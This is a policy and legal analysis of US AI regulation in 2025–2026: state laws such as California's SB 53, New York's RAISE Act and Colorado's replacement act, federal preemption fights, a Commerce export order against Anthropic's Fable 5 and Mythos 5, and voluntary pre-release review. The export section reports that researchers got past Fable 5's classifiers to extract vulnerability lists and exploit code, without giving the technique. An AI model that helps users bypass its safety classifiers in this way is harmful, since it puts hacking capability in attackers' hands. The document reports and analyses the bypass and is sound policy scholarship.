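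SB 53 doesn't let California block a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but he has since taken some steps toward it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that he signed a law in 2026 under which the state certifies independent organizations to check AI companies' safety claims. That September he also told state agencies to recommend further measures. Mills expects these to include reports of "loss-of-control incidents."

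New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally passed.

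Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, never took effect. Legislators passed it in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, postponed it to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It mostly requires disclosure. Developers must document their decision-making tools for the businesses that use them, and those businesses must notify people and give them further information after an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

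People can also correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. They can't sue; only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a court order described below holds back enforcement.

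Other states have gone further on some points. Illinois now requires yearly audits by an independent third party, according to 葉 (2026) in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Mills reports that Connecticut's 2026 act covers frontier models, hiring software and companion chatbots.

### The 99–1 vote

Congress came close to suspending state AI laws in 2025. On May 22 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's main tax and spending bill, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions.

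Republicans were moving the bill through the Senate by a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on federal money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 she offered an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate adopted it 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

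The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters of the moratorium had little to gain by voting for a measure that would fail anyway, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the episode showed that a ban on state laws with no federal rules in their place could not unite even a Republican majority. House leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed. Trump then turned to an executive order.

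### The order of December 11, 2025

Executive Order 14365 gave separate instructions, most with deadlines, to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulators.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI.

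Commerce had 90 days, until March 11, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that force models to alter truthful outputs or that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Commerce was then to make states with laws on the list ineligible for any money in the $42.45 billion federal broadband program that was not needed for building networks. Within 90 days of the list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, was to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models. The effects of these three steps are much harder to document than those of the task force.

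Trump's order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The commission released a proposal on July 1, almost four months after the March 2026 deadline, as Tech Policy Press noted. AI Law Wiki mistakenly gives the deadline as the date of the statement. By July, Colorado had repealed the law that, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), the order had singled out. The FTC's announcement still used Colorado's act as the example of a law that seems to coerce companies into altering their models' output. The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal until July 31.

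The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and the White House published its legislative framework in March. The order exempted child safety, most rules on data centers, and the states' own purchases and use of AI from the proposed preemption. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the task force can still sue over any state AI law the attorney general considers unlawful.

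### Why the order does not override state law

The Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and regulations that Congress has authorized override state law under the Supremacy Clause, but an executive order is not one of these.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice about Mexican prisoners on death row. Texas refused, and the Court sided with the state because no statute or self-executing treaty gave the president power to override its rules of criminal procedure. Trump's order has a weaker legal basis than Bush's memorandum, which relied on a treaty obligation. Trump's drafters seem to have understood the limit, since the order declares no state law void and every step in it depends on a court, an agency, a grant or a future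 bill.

Federal agencies also need a statute that lets them override state laws. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington let the FCC repeal its net neutrality rules but struck down its blanket ban on state versions, because the commission could not cite a statute that authorized it. A disclosure standard for AI models would need a statutory basis too, and Congress wrote the Communications Act to regulate communication by wire and radio. Courts let Congress attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband grant program in 2021.

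So a company that ignores SB 53 because of the order is still breaking California law.

### The arguments available in court

Federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In August 2025 a federal judge in California used this kind of reasoning to strike down a state law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. The state law contradicted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

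Frontier AI has no equivalent statute, so the FTC has tried to use its general ban on deception. The FTC argues that customers expect accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model toward other goals. By this reasoning, a state law that requires such steering requires deception, and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme. But a company can obey both the state law and the FTC's ban by telling its customers about the steering. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that the FTC framed its proposal as guidance rather than a rule, so a judge need not follow it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC can't preempt state laws that Congress has left in place, and that letting it decide which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. In *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment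 concerns* (2026), Miller and Whitford found that even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work.

Even if the FTC's legal theory were correct, it would hardly apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which require companies to publish plans and report accidents but do not regulate what a model answers.

A broader argument against state AI laws relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade among the states. Even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The argument looks promising for AI companies because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a separate one for California.

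But the pork industry made a similar argument and lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Farmers had challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the Supreme Court refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how businesses operated elsewhere. SB 53 treats companies inside and outside California the same, and publishing a safety plan is a lighter burden than rebuilding barns. The argument would be stronger against a state law that required changes to how a model is trained, particularly if another state required the opposite.

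Free speech has been the most successful argument so far, though mostly against laws about content. The judge who struck down the platform law also found that California's separate restrictions on election deepfakes violated the First Amendment. It is harder to predict how courts will rule on disclosure laws. Courts usually let governments require plain factual information about a product. But in 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states found that California probably could not make social media companies explain how they define hate speech and misinformation, because that forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A safety plan falls between the two, because it can contain both facts, such as the results of a hacking test, and claims that are partly opinion, such as an estimate of catastrophic risk.

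xAI is now testing how far this reasoning extends to AI. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). The company appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, urged the appeals court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that get accurate product information to the public. The decision will matter more for SB 53 than anything the task force has filed in Colorado.

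xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed the same day.

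### xAI and the United States against Colorado

xAI filed its case against Colorado's original act on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The company argued that the act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

The Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit on April 24. It relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination by the state, although Trump's order had listed interstate commerce first among the task force's arguments. Relying on equal protection made it easier to join, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to enter an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The judge granted the request the same day.

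*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, describes two claims the department made. The department argued that Colorado compelled companies to discriminate. The act covered unintended differences in how a system affected racial or other groups, so to avoid liability, a business would have to monitor its results by group and adjust the system until the numbers looked acceptable. The department also argued that Colorado permitted discrimination, because the act exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

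The second claim is narrower and probably easier to win, since a court could strike down the exemption and keep the rest of the law. A ruling for the first would have unsettled decades of civil rights law well beyond AI. Federal employment and housing laws already let people challenge practices that have unjustified unequal effects, whatever the employer or landlord intended. If Colorado could not require companies to look for such effects, it's hard to see why Congress can. Some conservative judges have raised that question about the federal laws, so the department's argument isn't frivolous.

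No court has ruled on either claim. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement at the parties' request. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not investigate or punish violations that happen before the court decides whether to block the law temporarily with a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after that decision. The pause expressly covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request the injunction. By mid-November, the only new docket entry on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

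Governor Polis signed the replacement law seventeen days after the pause. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it followed "months of legal and political" pressure, but the lawsuit was not the only cause. On March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, Polis's own working group had proposed a much narrower law that would take effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review attributed that effort only partly to the Trump administration and noted that earlier attempts at reform had stalled. Polis had also supported the ten-year moratorium. The federal intervention most likely helped a reluctant legislature pass changes that Polis already wanted.

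The administration got much of what it wanted without having to win in court. The law challenged in its complaint has been repealed, and the duty it objected to is gone. Enforcement of the new law is also on hold, although xAI has not yet told the court what it thinks is wrong with that law. California would be a harder target because its governor signed SB 53 and is looking for ways to extend it.

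### The case for one national rule

Businesses complain about the number of state laws and how much they differ. Colorado's new law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that they have "vastly different thresholds." An employer with staff in both states has to work out which of its tools each set of rules covers, then prepare separate notices and procedures.

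The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised a practical form of this complaint with Colorado in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that the final rules would arrive only shortly before companies had to follow them. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," but would not be bound by that later. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply and for a published estimate of the cost, which the state had not produced. These are fair requests for a better Colorado rule, and the state could grant them without federal help.

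The complaint is weaker for frontier developers. There are few of them, and New York amended its act to resemble California's SB 53, so a company can reuse most of its paperwork. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it. Officials who cite the race with China as a reason to oppose state laws would need to show that publishing a safety plan under both acts slows a company down.

A better argument for preemption is that California's legislators can in effect set national policy for people who never voted for them, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state and none can ignore its market. The legislature accepted this reasoning within California when it passed SB 53, which stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

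Congress can replace state law whenever it can agree on a federal one, but it has not done so. Until it does, California's SB 53 is the main law that requires frontier developers to report serious accidents to any government. Congress can also use state laws as models. If the duty to report within 15 days turns out to be useless or ruinous, legislators will learn that from California, with less harm than if the rule had applied nationwide. The strongest case for preemption therefore supports a federal law with comparable duties, which neither the 2025 moratorium nor the December order included.

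### Preemption bills in December 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws for three years, rather than the ten proposed earlier. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the suspension covers laws on AI development, so it would probably stop SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave most of Colorado's law in force, because Colorado mainly regulates how businesses use AI. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

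House Democrats rejected the exchange within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators were considering a stronger version by September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would override state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. This would give Washington a power over frontier models that no state has claimed, and Trump would have to sign the kind of general rule he has opposed for two years.

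Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will be able to demand more in return for preemption, though they'll still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. New York's act takes effect on January 1, before the new Congress begins.

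## Export controls applied to an AI model

While Congress argued over a federal standard, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export statute to take two American models off the market. Lawmakers wrote the statute mainly for goods and the know-how behind them, and it is still unclear how far it applies to models that people use over the internet.

### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology," which here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The drawings needed to build a machine tool, for example, are technology. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination,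 the buyer and the buyer's planned use.

US export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. Letting a German engineer read controlled drawings in Ohio, for example, counts as an export to Germany, as emailing them to Munich would. The legal term "foreign person" excludes green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but a California laboratory may still need a license before it gives some of its own employees access to controlled files.

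BIS normally adds items to its control list by publishing a rule. It can also require a license without publishing a rule, even for an unlisted item, by sending an "is informed" letter like the one that restricted Nvidia's chips in 2022. The regulations allow this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach certain users, such as a hostile country's military intelligence service. Someone who willfully breaks a license requirement can go to prison for up to 20 years.

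On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that set a worldwide license requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule made exceptions for companies from close allies and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. Days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule. It promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), and would not enforce the new requirements in the meantime, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). When Commerce acted against Anthropic a year later, it used a letter instead of a rule.

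### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release.

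Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials acted after learning of the report, within three days of the models' release.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 12 letter to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, required the company, until further notice, to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick didn't explain the requirement, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

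This was formally a license requirement, and Anthropic could have applied for a license. But the company had none when the letter arrived, so the requirement acted as an immediate ban, and both models went offline for everyone that night. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. Eleven days later, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place for a partial return, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now offer Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than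 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments on which Lutnick based the decision:

- Anthropic would look for security risks proactively and report them.
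- It would work with the government on how it releases current and future models.
- It would disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Commerce can bring the license requirement back if Anthropic fails to keep these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

These commitments cover how Anthropic secures and releases its products, including models that did not yet exist. None of them concerns foreigners, although the order was legally about foreign access. Lutnick seems to have used a power over exports to settle a dispute about safeguards, and the terms he obtained covered much more than the flaw that started the dispute.

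As its side of the bargain, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a broad release. It would quickly tell officials about significant ways to bypass its safeguards, set up teams to work on shared government priorities and give the government computing power for its own research. It also offered to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. These promises overlap with the early-review scheme in Trump's order of June 2.

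### Two accounts of the flaw

The government's version comes mostly from Sacks, by then a former official. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass that made a "cyber weapon" operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks accused it of putting a consumer product ahead of safety and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort. Baran adds that reviewers at the NSA shared Amazon's concerns.

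Anthropic called the bypass narrow. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the night of the order the company complained that the government had given it no specific details, and that it objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

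According to Anthropic's later account, Amazon's researchers had obtained a list of software vulnerabilities from Fable 5 and, for one of them, code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

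If that is right, the order kept very little from America's adversaries. They could get the same help from GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict, or from Kimi, which it had no practical way to switch off. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong reason to want this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the tests. Officials have published nothing comparable. Anthropic also reported that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That is hard to reconcile with the view that the old safeguards were too weak to let any foreigner use the model.

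The best reply for the government is that Fable 5's safeguards hold back more dangerous abilities than its rivals' do. A gap in them might give users access to the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas a gap in GPT-5.5's safeguards would expose only that model's own abilities. An official who saw one bypass three days after release could reasonably have worried that another would follow. Anthropic answers that researchers had found no universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, but it concedes that probably no model can be made fully resistant. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company, writing that a developer that keeps promoting its model as a weapon should expect officials to believe it sooner or later.

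The government's account of the alleged refusal has some support. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, and Anthropic's account of June 30 doesn't mention the subject. Anthropic also built a better classifier in about two weeks, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so a fix was available. But the new classifier stops harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic may have thought that drawback too great for a flaw it considered minor.

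Some observers suspected that officials meant to punish Anthropic. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products in February, during its dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. This doesn't prove the suspicion, since officials had received a specific report about Fable and lifted the controls fairly quickly, but the letter gave no reasons, so punishment can't be ruled out.

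### Model weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order's legal basis was plausible. He wrote before the wording of Lutnick's letter was public and argued that the order's legality depends on whether Commerce was controlling the models' weights, their dangerous outputs, or any use of them.

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights. They are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Sending the file to a server in Frankfurt would be an export in the ordinary sense, and the Biden rule had already treated weights as something BIS could license. Lutnick's wording also fits the view that the controls cover weights, because he required a license to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" and did not mention access to them.

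But customers using Fable 5 never receive its weights, which stay on the servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected almost none of the model's users. It would have applied to Anthropic's employees who are neither citizens nor green-card holders. Rozenshtein pointed out that these included some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

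### Dangerous outputs

Commerce could instead argue that some of a model's answers are exports. If "technology" means the information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and BIS controls certain hacking tools, then an answer explaining how to build such a tool might count as technology. Giving that answer to a user in another country would then be an export, whether a person or a model wrote it.

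This argument is sound for a small class of answers but weaker for those Amazon's researchers reportedly obtained. When BIS issued its controls on hacking tools in 2021, it excluded information that people exchange to report and fix vulnerabilities, because security work depends on that exchange. By Anthropic's account, the outputs in the report were mostly of this defensive kind, though the code that demonstrated an attack is closer to what the controls cover.

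The argument also can't easily justify a ban on everything else that Fable does. A Norwegian accountant who asks it to check a spreadsheet receives no controlled technology. To justify blocking her, Commerce would have to argue that the filters are so unreliable that only blocking all foreigners in advance is safe. Rozenshtein thought the order's legality depended on whether the filters were that unreliable, the factual question on which Anthropic and the government disagreed most.

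### Any remote use of the model

Anthropic understood the order to cover all foreign access, and Commerce apparently meant it to. The June 26 letter exempted approved organizations and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Such organizations normally use a model over the internet, so the exemption makes little sense unless Commerce thought this use needed a license.

Export controls have not usually covered the remote use of software. An export happens when an item leaves the country or when someone releases technology to a foreigner. A person who uses software on a distant server sends a request and gets back a result, but the software stays on the server. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS reasoned that providing computing capacity over the internet is a service and is not itself subject to the regulations. Letting a foreigner inspect an item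 counts as a release only if the inspection reveals technology or source code, and using a spreadsheet program, for example, doesn't reveal how its makers wrote it.

The government could reply that AI models are different because using one reveals something about it. A competitor can collect millions of a model's answers and train its own system to imitate them. That would be a reason to control bulk access by rival laboratories, but a poor reason to block an individual subscriber.

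A more promising argument relies on another part of the 2018 statute, which lets Commerce restrict Americans' activities when they relate to foreign military intelligence. Those activities can include providing services, so Commerce wouldn't need to show that anything had been exported. This argument fits the authority that Lutnick cited, but his letter required a license for exports and transfers, not for Americans' activities. The power also concerns help for particular foreign intelligence agencies, and most of Fable's users have no connection with one. Commerce would still need to show why the risk that a few users might pass on what they learned justified cutting off all of them.

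BIS has worked around the gap for chips. In a January 2026 rule, it required companies that want to export certain advanced chips to show that the recipient will screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. BIS has clear power over the physical chips, so it could attach these conditions on remote use to the export license. It had no such export to attach conditions to when a foreigner logged in to Fable 5 on an American server.

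Commerce had a good case for controlling the weights, an arguable one for some outputs and a weak one for ordinary remote use, where the order had most of its effect. Anthropic chose not to challenge the order in court. Given the criminal penalties in the letter, a company would have been reckless to keep serving foreign customers on the basis of a 2009 advisory opinion.

### The Remote Access Security Act

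Congress was already considering a bill to fill this gap. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the 2018 statute to let Commerce control remote access in the same way as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

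If this bill had been law in June 2026, the order against Anthropic would have had a much stronger legal basis. The bill covers every foreign person, including those who log in from inside the United States, and it is not limited to chips. Lutnick would have had to find a serious risk, but the bill doesn't require him to publish that finding. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, though it would not need their approval. That duty refers to regulations, so it might not apply to a letter to a single company.

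The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in early December.

Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had introduced a narrower version in December 2025. It applies when people or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea use cloud infrastructure to reach items on the Commerce control list. The sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad. McCormick said in his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access.

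His statement is awkward for the administration. If BIS can't stop a Chinese company from using an American chip over the internet, it's hard to see how it can stop a Canadian law firm from using an American model. But the statement isn't conclusive, because legislators often pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and a court would give little weight to one senator's press release.

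The narrower approach now looks more likely to pass. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach three export control bills to the annual defense bill. The bills include language backed by McCormick against Chinese AI firms that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. Congress had not passed the package by December 5. Even if it does, a provision aimed at Chinese users of chips would do little to support another worldwide order against an American model.

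### Who lost access

The Biden rule gave companies four months to prepare, while Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic one evening, with no public comment or stated reasons. Lutnick relaxed and then ended the controls just as informally. Acting this quickly is an advantage in a real emergency, such as if a bypass did let anyone attack a power grid with Fable 5, because BIS would not have to spend months collecting comments first. But it also lets officials act before anyone has checked whether the bypass is serious. Anthropic's tests of rival models came out only after its own had been offline for more than two weeks.

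The order legally applied to foreigners, yet American citizens also lost access to Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses that had built the model into their products to look for every internal tool, sales system or automated agent that might send requests to either model, including tools that switch automatically to a developer's newest model. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company could have a compliance problem if a foreign employee used such a tool in an American office.

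The order was meant to prevent attacks, but it also disrupted defensive security work. For two weeks, Glasswing partners lost the model they had been using to find weaknesses before attackers did. Axios reported that allied countries lost a tool they used for cyber defense. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly that the ban was holding up legitimate defensive research.

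For two weeks, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models. Kahn reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted such treatment would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. Two weeks is probably too short to have caused many departures. A standing control on model weights would be more serious, because it would make eligibility for the work depend on nationality, and frontier developers depend heavily on foreign researchers.

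HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only them. American users, who have the most influence in Washington, would keep their access, which would make it easier for the government to use the power again.

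## Voluntary agreements and whether they work as licensing

Ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Trump signed an order meant to give the government an early look at such models with their developers' consent. Over the next four months, officials added a private review framework and a public safety accord. These measures are all voluntary on paper, and no law requires companies to get the government's approval before releasing a model. Critics on both the left and the right argue that companies now need it anyway, and call this de facto licensing.

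### From an "FDA for AI" to the June order

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it decided for itself which organizations could use the model to look for weaknesses in their software. Officials had reason to want a say, because federal networks needed repairs before attackers got a similar model, and intelligence agencies could use the same abilities. But with Biden's AI order revoked, nothing in federal law required a developer to tell the government that such a model existed.

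*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, so the comparison implied that AI companies would also have to wait for permission.

The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on May 21, then canceled at the last moment. Lennett attributes this to overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted." Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. But the draft, like the final order, expressly ruled out an approval requirement.

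Trump signed the revised version in private on June 2. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the two notable changes were that the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and that the commerce secretary gained a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had "lost the war," since Trump still signed nearly the same document.

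### Designation, early access and trusted partners

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review. Suppose a developer is training a model that seems unusually good at hacking. Under the text published by the White House, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure its hacking ability with classified benchmarks. The NSA's director decides whether it crosses the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, Trump's science adviser and the head of CISA.
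3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

This sequence is meant to give defenders a head start. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting critical infrastructure among the order's aims.

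The 30-day limit covers only the government's lead over the trusted partners. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order's test is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The law firm Ropes & Gray objects that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified standard, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria. Developers can ask, though, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate." Keeping the exact tests secret is reasonable, because a company that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify keeping secret the general standard or what happens to a model that meets it.

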